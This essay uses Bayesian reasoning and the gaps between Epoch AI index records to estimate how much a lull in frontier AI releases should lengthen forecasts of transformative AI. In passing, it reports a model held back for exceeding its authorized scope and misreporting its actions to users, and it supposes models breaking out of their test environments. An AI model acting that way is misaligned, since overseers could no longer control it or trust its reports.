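# How long a quiet period in frontier AI releases must last before it should lengthen timelines

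## What a quiet period is and what it might show

A quiet period in frontier artificial intelligence (AI) is a time when the public sees no advance in the most capable models. Some forecasters take one as a sign that AI able to transform the economy is further off than they had thought. Suppose a reader gives even odds that such AI will exist by 2032, and then four months pass in which no company releases a notable model. Should the reader move the forecast to a later date, and if so, by weeks or by years?

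No quiet period is under way in early December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the capability index of the research organisation Epoch AI (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The practical question is how to interpret the next lull, and how people should have interpreted earlier ones. Four months would be a long lull by recent standards. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the same index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

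### Timelines and yardsticks

A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to transformative AI arriving at different dates. "Transformative" has no agreed threshold. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written at the start of 2025, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs that appear. He chose that level because seriously world-changing effects might start roughly there.

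The possible arrival dates for transformative AI can usefully be reduced to two hypotheses. Under short timelines, it arrives within a few years, and under long timelines, it takes a decade or more. Leaving out the dates in between is a real loss, but most arguments about lulls are between short and long timelines. Lengthening one's timelines then means moving probability from the short hypothesis to the long one.

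Newman wrote a scenario for each. In the slow one, bigger models bring disappointing gains. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, keep improving on well-defined tasks but do poorly on messy ones. The breakthroughs that would fix this come only every few years, and AI has had no world-changing impact by 2035. In the fast one, machine-generated training data makes up for the shortage of human text, AI speeds up AI research, and several breakthroughs come close together. Even then, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a lot of extra luck.

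A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, whether or not it is on sale. But outsiders can score only the models they can access, and they mostly rely on two measures.

The first is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one scale for comparing models over time. In a table by Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, and a model is "on trend" when it lands near that line. Four months of normal progress is therefore between four and five points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, for example, is about 146 to about 158. Some of the error may be common to all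 models and cancel out when two are compared, but a record set by a small margin, or a narrow miss, still deserves little trust. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none of them, including the two ECI leaders, met the standard for an employee.

The other yardstick is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses to measure the length of tasks a model can complete. Length means how long a task takes a skilled human, and the model must complete tasks of that length at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and related fields. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the horizon doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months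 since. On that trend, it should have doubled once during our reader's silent four months. But Wiblin adds that the best models have reached the top of METR's task set, so METR can no longer measure their horizons precisely. A flat stretch could now reflect a lack of harder tasks rather than slower progress.

### Three situations that people call a lull

Periods with no new models at all hardly happen across the industry any more. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together released 44 models in 2026 up to 18 November, or about one a week, by the count in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). There can still be long gaps in a single developer's top line. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, and the next Astra model came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI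 said the model fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. If one takes OpenAI at its word, that gap was evidence about its bar for release, and hardly any evidence about what it could build. To infer a lack of capability from a lack of releases, one has to assume that the company would have released a better model if it had one.

In some quiet periods, companies release new models but none sets a new record. GPT-4's year at the top is the clearest example. Other companies kept releasing models, but none took the lead until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A record gap is the number of days between two successive public models that each set a new best score on a chosen index. A long record gap is better evidence about capability than an absence of releases, because it at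 least shows that the models companies were willing to release fell short of the best.

A long gap between records is still imperfect evidence. Many new models are not built to set records. Meta's Muse Ember, for instance, is a cheap model for repetitive tasks. A long gap may also follow one unusually large jump, because rivals need time to catch up even if they are improving as fast as before. The gap also depends on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two leaders on the ECI, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting stays ahead of it on the index of another benchmarking firm, Artificial Analysis. Someone who watched only that index would have seen a major release but no new record.

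A period can seem quiet when new models keep setting records but none breaks above the trend. Wiblin says GPT-5 was exactly on the existing capabilities trend but a massive flop in the public imagination. By October 2025 the mood was gloomy, and Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had impressed many programmers, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin's own video on why timelines were getting longer came out just as opinion turned. Yet he says that even on the most pessimistic reading of the ECI, AI was advancing as fast in late 2025 as it ever had.

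Epoch AI dates a real break above the trend to April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90%. Claude Mythos, an unusually large Anthropic model of 2026, looked for a while like another. On Anthropic's own variant of the index, it represented about six months of progress in three. Anthropic's next model, two months later, was back at the old rate. Wiblin suspects that the jump came from the model's size and would not last, though he stresses that he has only two data points.

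How much the absence of such a break should matter depends on why someone held short timelines. A forecaster who extends the ECI line expected steady records and has got them, so has no reason to revise. Newman thinks AGI within three or four years would need at least one breakthrough a year on a par with the arrival of reasoning models, meaning a fundamentally new technique and not just an impressive new model. A year without one would count against his fast path even if the ECI kept rising steadily. I would not make the requirement that strict, given what happened with Opus 4.5.

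Before that model, Wiblin saw no progress on the supposed blockers, such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training). The best explanation he has found is that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning made errors at each step rare enough for long tasks to succeed. If ordinary scaling can achieve what seemed to require a new idea, a year without new ideas is weaker evidence for long timelines than Newman's scheme implies.

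### Evidence of delay and causes of delay

A lull can be linked to later arrival in two ways. It can be evidence that progress was harder all along than people thought, or it can itself delay arrival because people stop work for a while. Newman separates the two by leaving catastrophes and deliberate pauses out of his slow scenario, so its slowness comes only from the difficulty of the problem and the ordinary frictions of adoption. OpenAI's brief halt in training its most capable systems, which Bloomberg also reports, is a lull of the second kind.

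The sizes differ a good deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Nobody knows of an ECI score at which AI becomes transformative, but suppose it is 42 points above today's best. At 14 points a year, reaching it takes three years. If every developer stops for two months and then resumes at the old rate, it takes three years and two months.

Now suppose that nobody stops, but a lull persuades the forecaster that there is a 10% chance that the true rate has fallen to 7 points a year. At that rate the climb takes six years, and the expected wait becomes

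$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 6 = 3.3 \text{ years},$$

which is between three and four months longer than before. A fairly small change of mind about the rate outweighs a complete two-month halt. It also changes the shape of the forecast, since the halt moves every date by the same two months while the doubt about the rate puts a one-in-ten chance on a delay of three years.

A halt can delay arrival by more or less than its own length. The delay is shorter than the halt if research continues and chips accumulate in the meantime, or if only one developer stops. It is longer if the halt leads to lasting restrictions or drives away investors.

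A quiet period can also delay progress while giving evidence for shorter timelines. If a company stops training because its models have broken out of their test environments, the halt delays its next model a little, but it also shows that the current models can break out. A forecaster should add the delay to their timeline but should not treat the halt as a sign that progress has become difficult.

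### Four explanations of a silence

Suppose the four months have passed and the reader knows only that no advance has appeared. There are four possible explanations, and how the reader should update their timelines depends on which is correct.

- *Chance.* Releases come at irregular intervals even when progress is steady, so an occasional long gap calls for no update.
- *A stall*, meaning a real stop or sharp slowing of progress inside the laboratories. This is the case in which the forecast should lengthen, possibly by years, because the rate of progress itself has changed.
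- *A longer release lag.* The release lag, L, is the time between the end of a model's training and its public release; if it grows from two months to four, the public waits an extra two months once and the old rhythm then resumes, so public arrival moves by about two months and arrival inside the laboratory does not move.
- *Withholding.* A developer keeps a stronger model to itself or to a few selected users, so the frontier has advanced out of sight and a reader who lengthens the forecast has moved it the wrong way.

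Labs could plausibly be withholding models during a quiet period. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Some restrictions hide much less. Organisations must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is open to anyone but has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. The public can therefore judge most of what Mythos can do by using Fable.

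More than one of these explanations can be true at once, as when a developer spends longer on safety tests and gives a few customers early access. At first, they all look alike from outside. A reader who wants to lengthen a forecast has to show that a stall explains the quiet period better than the other three explanations do. Four quiet months support that case only if they would be more likely under a stall than without one.

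## How silence becomes evidence

Four months without an advance can count in favour of long timelines. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" would rule this out if it were literally true, but the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in a 2009 paper that nobody can take it literally. Read charitably, it means that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence of absence. How weak depends on how likely the evidence was to turn up.

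### Bayes' rule for a silence

Let A mean that at least one advance appears in some fixed stretch of time, and S that none does. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns the reader's old odds into new ones with one multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{long}\mid S)}{P(\text{short}\mid S)} = \frac{P(\text{long})}{P(\text{short})} \times B, \qquad B = \frac{P(S\mid \text{long})}{P(S\mid \text{short})} = \frac{1-P(A\mid \text{long})}{1-P(A\mid \text{short})}$$

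B is the Bayes factor of the silence. It is above 1, and the silence lengthens timelines, if and only if an advance was more likely under short timelines than under long ones. If an advance was equally likely under both, B is 1 and the silence should not change timelines.

Suppose short timelines gave a 90% chance of an advance in the period and long timelines gave 60%. Silence then had a 10% chance under short timelines and a 40% chance under long ones, so B is 4. If a rarer advance had a 5% chance under short timelines and a 2% chance under long ones, seeing it would multiply the odds on short timelines by 2.5, but not seeing it would give a B of only 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and rationality, gives the example of fossils in his essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). They form so rarely that a gap in the record is very weak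 evidence that a species never existed.

His main example is of someone reading the evidence backwards. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then a senior official in California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested that a hidden network was waiting for its moment. A hidden network might well wait, but a lack of sabotage is even more likely if there is no network, so it was evidence against one. People make Warren's argument about AI when they take a lull as proof that the laboratories have something enormous. A lull supports that idea only if laboratories with something enormous are *more* likely to keep quiet than laboratories with nothing to show.

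Logic textbooks have long listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. A standard example is that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, defend some versions of it as legitimate reasoning and describe the textbook cases as weak rather than unsound. The ghost argument is weak because nobody would expect to have a disproof even if ghosts didn't exist. By contrast, a railway timetable that shows no stop at a village is nearly conclusive evidence that trains don't stop there, because timetables list every stop. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir later reported experimental evidence for the Bayesian account, and Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended it to other supposed fallacies, such as circular arguments. On their account, the strength of such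 an argument depends on its content, not its form.

Sober's example of a fishing net shows how the public record of AI might differ from a timetable. Someone hauls a net out of a lake and finds that every fish in it is more than ten inches long. If the holes in the net let every shorter fish escape, the catch doesn't favour the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are that long over the hypothesis that only half are, because it would look the same either way. Sober calls this an observation selection effect, in which the method of looking determines what anyone can see. Similarly, the public sees only the models that companies choose to show. If companies would hold back their best models whether or not progress had slowed, their silence isn't evidence of a slowdown.

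Silence can also matter when a company does release a model. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) studies faint praise, where mildly good information lowers people's opinion of someone, and explains the drop as an inference from missing critical evidence. A referee who had seen brilliant work would have mentioned it. Similarly, if a company advertises a flagship model's price and tone but omits the hard benchmarks, readers can reasonably lower their estimate of the model, provided the company normally publishes those scores when they are good.

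### What a breakthrough and its absence have to add up to

In a companion essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky sets out a constraint on anyone who plans to update on news. Before the news arrives, the average of the beliefs they might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the belief they hold now:

$$P(\text{short}) = P(\text{short}\mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{short}\mid S)\,P(S)$$

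If the average were any higher, they would already expect to be persuaded and should have moved today. Rearranging the terms gives the sizes of the two updates:

$$\underbrace{P(\text{short}) - P(\text{short}\mid S)}_{\text{fall on silence}} = \frac{P(A)}{P(S)} \times \underbrace{\bigl(P(\text{short}\mid A) - P(\text{short})\bigr)}_{\text{rise on an advance}}$$

Anyone who would shorten their timelines after a breakthrough must lengthen them if it doesn't happen. A breakthrough in any given quarter is usually less likely than not, and in that case its absence lengthens timelines by less than the breakthrough would have shortened them.

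Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 50% probability and thinks a breakthrough this quarter has a 30% chance if timelines are short and a 10% chance if they are long. The overall chance of a breakthrough is then 20%. The forecaster's probability of short timelines rises to 75% if the breakthrough comes and falls to 43.75% if it doesn't. The 20% chance of a 25-point rise exactly balances the 80% chance of a 6.25-point fall.

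The constraint is easy to break without noticing, because people hear about only one outcome at a time. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote in 1631 that judges in witch trials took both fear and calm in an imprisoned woman as proof of guilt. A commentator who treats every big release as a sign of acceleration and every lull as a sign of secret progress is reasoning like those judges. Either reading could be right, but holding both about the same kind of release is inconsistent.

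Many people also break the constraint in a less obvious way, by leaving their forecasts unchanged in months without a startling model, even though they would shorten them by a year if one appeared. Each quiet month calls for only a small revision, which is easy to skip, but over a few years the skipped revisions leave them with shorter timelines than their evidence supports.

### A formula for two rates

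The update depends on the length of the silence, so write B(t) for the Bayes factor of a silence lasting t days. The simplest model assumes that advances arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per day under short timelines and *b* per day under long ones. "At random" here means that every day has the same small chance of an advance, whatever happened the day before. The chance of getting through one day without an advance is then 1 − *a* under short timelines, and the chance of getting through t days is that number multiplied by itself t times, which for a small *a* is very nearly $e^{-at}$. The same steps give $e^{-bt}$ under long timelines. Dividing the second by the first,

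$$B(t) = \frac{e^{-bt}}{e^{-at}} = e^{(a-b)t}$$

To find how long a silence must last to reach some chosen factor K, set B(t) equal to K and take logarithms:

$$t_K = \frac{\ln K}{a-b}$$

Suppose the average gap between advances is 51 days under short timelines and 100 days under long ones. Then *a* is 1/51, *b* is 1/100, and the difference is about 0.0096 per day. Shifting the odds toward long timelines by a factor of 3 takes about 114 days of silence, and a factor of 10 takes just under 240.

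A 120-day silence had about a 10% chance under short timelines and a 30% chance under long ones. It was surprising either way, but B is about 3.2. If even odds on AI by 2032 can stand for even odds between short and long timelines, the probability of long timelines rises from 50% to 76% for the reader who began with even odds.

That is a large shift, and it depends heavily on the assumed 100-day gap. If long timelines predicted an average gap of 60 days instead, the two hypotheses would make almost the same prediction, and a quiet period would have to last 374 days to produce a factor of 3. The formula depends on the difference between the two rates, so knowing one precisely is little use without knowing the other.

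The balance between rises and falls also changes with the length of the period. With gaps of 51 and 100 days, and even odds at the start:

| Period | Chance of at least one advance | Probability of short timelines if one appears | Probability of short timelines if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35% | 63% | 43% |
| 120 days | 80% | 56% | 24% |

The less likely outcome moves the forecast more. If advances normally come every couple of months, a single month of silence is likely and moves the forecast less than an advance would, but four months of silence is unlikely and moves it more. The claim that silence moves the forecast "usually by less" is therefore true of rare breakthroughs and short waits, but not of long waits for frequent advances.

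Each silent day in this example raises the odds on long timelines by about 1%. An advance multiplies those odds by *b*/*a*, or 0.51, which cancels about 70 silent days. Counting only the quiet days therefore overstates the odds. A silence of 114 days multiplies them by about 3, but if it ends in an advance, the combined factor is about 1.5.

### Lulls that people notice because they are long

A related mistake is to consider only the lulls that attract attention. If the average gap is 51 days, about one gap in nine or ten will last longer than 114 days by chance. With about seven gaps in a year, roughly half of all years would contain such a lull even if short timelines were true. Someone who applies the formula only to the longest gap of each year will therefore find evidence for long timelines nearly every other year.

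The remedy is to count the whole record. For n advances in T days, the factor becomes

$$B = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{n} e^{(a-b)T}$$

Seven advances in 365 days give a B of about 0.3, which favours short timelines by more than three to one. A four-month gap within that year would not change this, because the other advances would have come quickly enough to make up for it.

These figures also assume that releases happen at random. Companies sometimes launch within days of a rival, and those launches are not independent. If advances always came in pairs, each pair would count as one event, so both rates would halve and a factor of 3 would take about 229 days of silence instead of 114. A regular schedule has the opposite effect. If companies released a new record almost exactly every 51 days under short timelines, 40 days of silence would be no evidence against short timelines, but 80 days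 would be strong evidence.

### Do short timelines predict more visible advances?

Everything so far assumes that *a* is larger than *b*, which is reasonable if the two hypotheses disagree about speed. If each record added about two points, a record every 51 days would produce Epoch AI's trend of 14 ECI points a year. Records of the same size every 100 days would add about seven points a year, and someone who believes in the slower rate should expect more quiet months.

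But people can also disagree about the distance left to transformative AI. Suppose two forecasters both accept 14 points a year, but one thinks AI becomes transformative 42 points above today's best model and the other thinks it takes 140. The first expects it in three years and the second in ten, yet both expect the same number of records over the next four months. For them *a* equals *b*, so a lull gives neither any reason to move towards the other's view. It might persuade both that progress has slowed and so push back both dates, but they would still disagree about the distance.

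The assumption could also fail if the path to transformative AI is uneven. In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about this online with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. Christiano thought AI would develop like most technologies that many people work on, with big jumps becoming rarer as the industry grows. Yudkowsky, who had shorter timelines, thought that existing systems lacked some key insight and that progress could leap once someone found it.

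Someone waiting for an insight has little reason to expect steady progress before it arrives. Yudkowsky had a rough feeling that AI had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but he still said that the final stretch might begin in 2022. When readers of the debate asked how long a lull would have to last to surprise each side, one of them guessed that it would surprise Yudkowsky much less than Christiano but could not give a length, and nobody else gave one.

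Christiano went further, saying that low overall growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's picture, because he himself was forecasting very fast growth and Yudkowsky's picture allowed AI to stay small. He was talking about the size of the industry, which is broader than model releases. Still, a long lull could move someone who thinks like Christiano towards the view of Yudkowsky, who had shorter timelines.

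One commenter in the later discussion disagreed, arguing that Yudkowsky's predictions about lulls probably depend more on his shorter timelines than on his belief in jumps, since someone who expects the end soon has little room for a long pause before it. The commenter added that lulls are easier to produce than spurts, because slower growth in investment is enough to cause a lull. Both camps therefore have reason to expect some lulls and to treat any particular lull as weaker evidence.

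The formula can accommodate both camps. Let a fraction *w* of the probability on short timelines belong to a version that expects jumps and finds lulls exactly as likely as long timelines do. The rest belongs to the steady version, against which the silence has the factor K. The Bayes factor against short timelines as a whole is then

$$B = \frac{K}{(1-w) + wK}$$

With *w* at one half, 114 days of silence give a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. A longer silence adds little, because B can never exceed 1/*w*, which is 2 here. For a reader who starts at even odds between short and long timelines, the 114 days lower the probability of the steady version of short timelines from 25% to 10%. They raise the probability of the version with jumps from 25% to 30% and of long timelines from 50% to 60%. With *w* at one tenth, the factor is 2.5 and the ceiling is 10. Forecasters therefore need to know how much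 of their probability on short timelines assumes jumps before they can draw conclusions from a lull.

### Can a theory of jumps absorb anything?

One complaint is that a person who expects jumps can never be wrong, because they can treat steady progress as the lead-up to the jump and a lull as the wait for the insight. Christiano made a version of this complaint during the debate, when he said that Yudkowsky avoided committing himself on almost anything that would happen before the end. Yudkowsky himself criticized such theories in his essay on absence of evidence, writing that "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome you have zero knowledge." He also complained that people can always find a trend line afterwards that fits what happened.

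A forecaster who leaves plenty of room for lulls must put less probability on steady progress, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one. Suppose one forecaster expects steady progress and gives a 90% chance that the next record will arrive between 30 and 70 days after the last, while another expects jumps and gives that range only 30%. Each record that arrives in the range shifts the odds towards the steady forecaster by a factor of 3, and each one that falls outside it shifts them the other way by a factor of 7, so two records on schedule outweigh one that isn't. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of scoring. He described his own position as ignorance about the near future, and invited anyone who found the world more orderly to make the predictions and take the credit.

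This reply works only if somebody records the forecasts and checks them. In the debate, Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity, while Yudkowsky was reluctant to bet against trends he had no special reason to doubt. If both make the same forecast for the next few years, what happens in those years can't favor one view over the other, whether releases are rare or frequent.

Yudkowsky expected transformative AI to arrive before AI had large economic effects. One participant in the later discussion noticed that this rules out a long plateau at a high level of capability, because businesses would eventually put such systems to use. Cotra argued more generally that Yudkowsky presented himself as the more uncertain of the two but was more confident that powerful AI would come soon. Time passing without powerful AI is evidence against that view, even if the pace of releases is not. If someone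 spreads the arrival date evenly over the next five years, four months without an arrival removes one fifteenth of that probability, for a Bayes factor of about 1.07. It takes two and a half years to reach a factor of 2. A forecaster whose short timelines rest entirely on an unpredictable jump should lengthen them at that slow pace, regardless of how many new records are set in the meantime.

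## How often the frontier normally advances

Since early 2024, a new model has set the record on the ECI about once every seven or eight weeks, so four months without a new record is a little more than twice the usual gap. Whether such a gap is rare depends on how much the gaps vary and, to a surprising degree, on what counts as an advance.

### The record gaps since GPT-4

Epoch AI's table of September 2026 gives release dates and scores for the models on the index. The series below lists, in order of release, only the models that scored higher than every earlier model. The score for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, comes from a later Epoch AI page.

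| Record-holder | Release date | ECI | Days to next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
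| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 86 |
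| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 67 or fewer |

GPT-4's lead lasted 352 days, far longer than any of the 17 gaps between frontier advances from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-6 Astra. Those gaps add up to 917 days, with a mean of 54 days, a median of 49, and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of about 26.

A July 2026 analysis by Epoch AI gives slightly different figures. It dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier, so o1 leads for 98 days instead of 104. It also has one more record-holder, probably Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and beat GPT-5.2 Pro on the July scores but not on the September ones. Counting it splits the same 917 days into 18 gaps, one of them zero days long, and the mean gap is 51 days. The mean without it, 54 days, is the better estimate because two launches on one day are hardly separate advances, but the difference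 is small.

The flagships of November 2026 fit the series. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight days later. Hong puts both at the top of the index. If each took the record in turn and no other model took it in between, there are now 19 gaps, with a mean of 52 days and a standard deviation of 26. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of the lead between laboratories since GPT-4. The table has ten up to September, and would also have 12 if Anthropic took the lead in November and OpenAI took it back.

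Long gaps have mostly ended in large jumps. Four of the 17 gaps lasted more than 80 days, and the records that ended them raised the top score by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 1.6 for records that ended shorter gaps. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they look more like delays in progress than a lack of it.

### More regular than random arrivals

The simple formula for a silence assumed that advances arrive at random. Gaps between random arrivals follow an exponential distribution, in which very short gaps are the most common and the standard deviation equals the mean. The standard deviation of the real gaps is only half their mean. If advances arrived at random, about a quarter of the gaps would be shorter than 16 days. None of the 17 is that short, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The eight days between the November flagships may be the first gap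 under 16 days.

A gamma distribution suits more regular waits. It treats a wait as several stages in a row, each of random length, and its "shape" is the number of stages. A shape of 1 gives the exponential distribution, and a very large shape gives something close to a fixed timetable. An estimate of the shape is the mean gap divided by the standard deviation, squared. For a mean of 51 days and a standard deviation of 26, that is about 4. This number only sets how regular the gaps are and doesn't imply that a frontier model passes through exactly four stages.

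Write m for the mean gap and x for 4t/m. Under a gamma distribution of shape 4, the chance that a gap T lasts longer than t days is

$$P(T>t) = e^{-x}\left(1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^3}{6}\right)$$

With a mean of 51 days, the two distributions nearly agree about ordinary gaps and disagree more and more about long ones:

| Length of gap | Exponential | Gamma, shape 4 | Actual gaps, February 2024 to September 2026 |
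|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 days | 38% | 45% | 8 of 17 |
| Over 100 days | 14% | 5% | 1 of 17 |
| Over 120 days | 10% | 1.6% | none |
| Over 150 days | 5% | 0.3% | none |

The chance of a gap between records lasting four months, as the reader's has, is one in ten if records arrive at random (an exponential distribution), but less than one in fifty if they are spaced as regularly as they have been recently (a gamma distribution). In a year with about seven gaps, the chance that at least one lasts more than 100 days is about 65% under the exponential distribution and 29% under the gamma.

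The difference comes from the hazard, which is the chance that a record arrives tomorrow given that none has arrived yet. Under the exponential distribution, which describes random arrivals, the hazard is 2% every day. Under the gamma distribution, it is 0.3% on day 10, 3.5% on day 51 and about 5% on day 100. After 100 days without a record, the average remaining wait is still 51 days under the exponential distribution, the same as at the start, but 18 days under the gamma distribution.

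It makes sense that the weekly chance of a new record for AI models rises the longer the last one stands. Just after a record, rivals have a higher score to beat, and the laboratory that set it has usually just released the best model it had ready. As the weeks pass, the next models get closer to completion. The first few weeks of a quiet period are therefore almost no evidence of a slowdown, and each further week adds more evidence than the one before.

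### Why 0.3% is too small

Seventeen gaps are too few to estimate the gamma distribution's shape parameter precisely. A shape of 3 fits almost as well as 4, and it more than doubles the chance of a gap over 150 days, to 0.7%. More seriously, the fit leaves out the longest gap on record, GPT-4's 352 days, and gives a gap that long a chance of about four in a billion. Adding it to the other 17 raises the mean to about 70 days and the standard deviation to about 75, so the gaps no longer look regular. An exponential distribution with that mean gives a gap over 150 days a 12% chance.

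A good argument for leaving out GPT-4's gap is that the pace of progress has changed since then. Epoch AI's trend line for models that don't reason step by step, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability for such a change and found one in the ECI and some of the others. METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024 according to Epoch AI, six months after the break in the ECI. The recent gaps belong to a faster period, so a forecaster who wants to describe that period is right to fit them separately.

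But the pace has changed once and could change again. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that progress falls back to 6 points a year, while each new record still adds the same number of points. In that slow case, the average gap would grow from 51 days to 119, and the chance of a gap longer than 150 days would be 26%. Weighting the fast and slow cases by their probabilities puts the overall chance at about 3%, ten times the 0.3% suggested by recent gaps, so 0.3% is too low an estimate. Nine-tenths of the 3% comes from the slow case, so a gap that long would be evidence that progress had slowed.

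### Records by a hair

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a new record and acknowledges that some leads ended by differences within the margin of error. In the September table, o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points. Counting only models that beat the last counted record by at least one point removes four of the records since February 2024 and leaves 13 gaps between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-6 Astra. These gaps average 67 days, with a standard deviation of 40. Four last more than 100 days, and the longest, from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, lasts 133.

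This change of definition matters more than the choice between the two distributions. With a gamma distribution fitted to the clearer records, the chance of a four-month gap is 10% instead of 1.6%, and the chance of a gap over 150 days is 4% instead of 0.3%. So a forecaster who dismisses narrow wins during a lull must also drop them from the baseline, or the lull will look far more unusual than it is.

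A record set by a narrow margin can also disappear when scores are updated. In June 2026 Epoch AI announced that Fable 5 had set a new high of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro (ProPakistani, 2026). GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points in the July analysis, and Fable 5 led by 0.8 in September. Neither model had changed, but Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, so new results for some models can shift the scores of others. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's table had GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, more than two points below its September score. If July's order had held, two unremarkable gaps of 47 and 86 days would have merged into one of 133 days, the longest since GPT-4.

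Epoch AI scores a model only after it has results on at least four benchmarks, so the most recent weeks of the index can look quiet just because testing is unfinished. Anyone measuring a current quiet period should first check which new models still lack a score.

### Every model, every flagship, or one laboratory

Most people don't follow the ECI but do notice launches, which are much more frequent than records. The widest count comes from Epoch AI's September table, which lists 58 models released between January and mid-August 2026. Four of them set a record. Newspapers and bloggers count more narrowly. Amar Ujala counted 44 models, with 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates 67 flagship releases by seven laboratories between March 2023 and July 2026.

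| What counts as an advance | Average gap in days | Average gaps in 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Any model that Epoch AI scored, January to mid-August 2026 | 4 | 31 |
| Models from four companies, January to 18 November 2026 (Amar Ujala) | 7 | 16 |
| Flagships from seven laboratories, January to mid-July 2026 (Segreto) | 8 | 15 |
| Anthropic's flagships alone, same period (Segreto) | 29 | 4 |
| OpenAI's flagships alone, same period (Segreto) | 35 | 3 |
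| ECI records since February 2024 | 54 | 2 |
| ECI records by at least one point | 67 | 2 |

Four months without any new model from anyone would be extraordinary and would probably mean that something outside research had stopped the industry, but four months without an ECI record would be unusual but possible. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which gap is measured as well as how long it lasts. Comparing a gap between records with the usual gap between launches, for example, would overstate the case for a slowdown.

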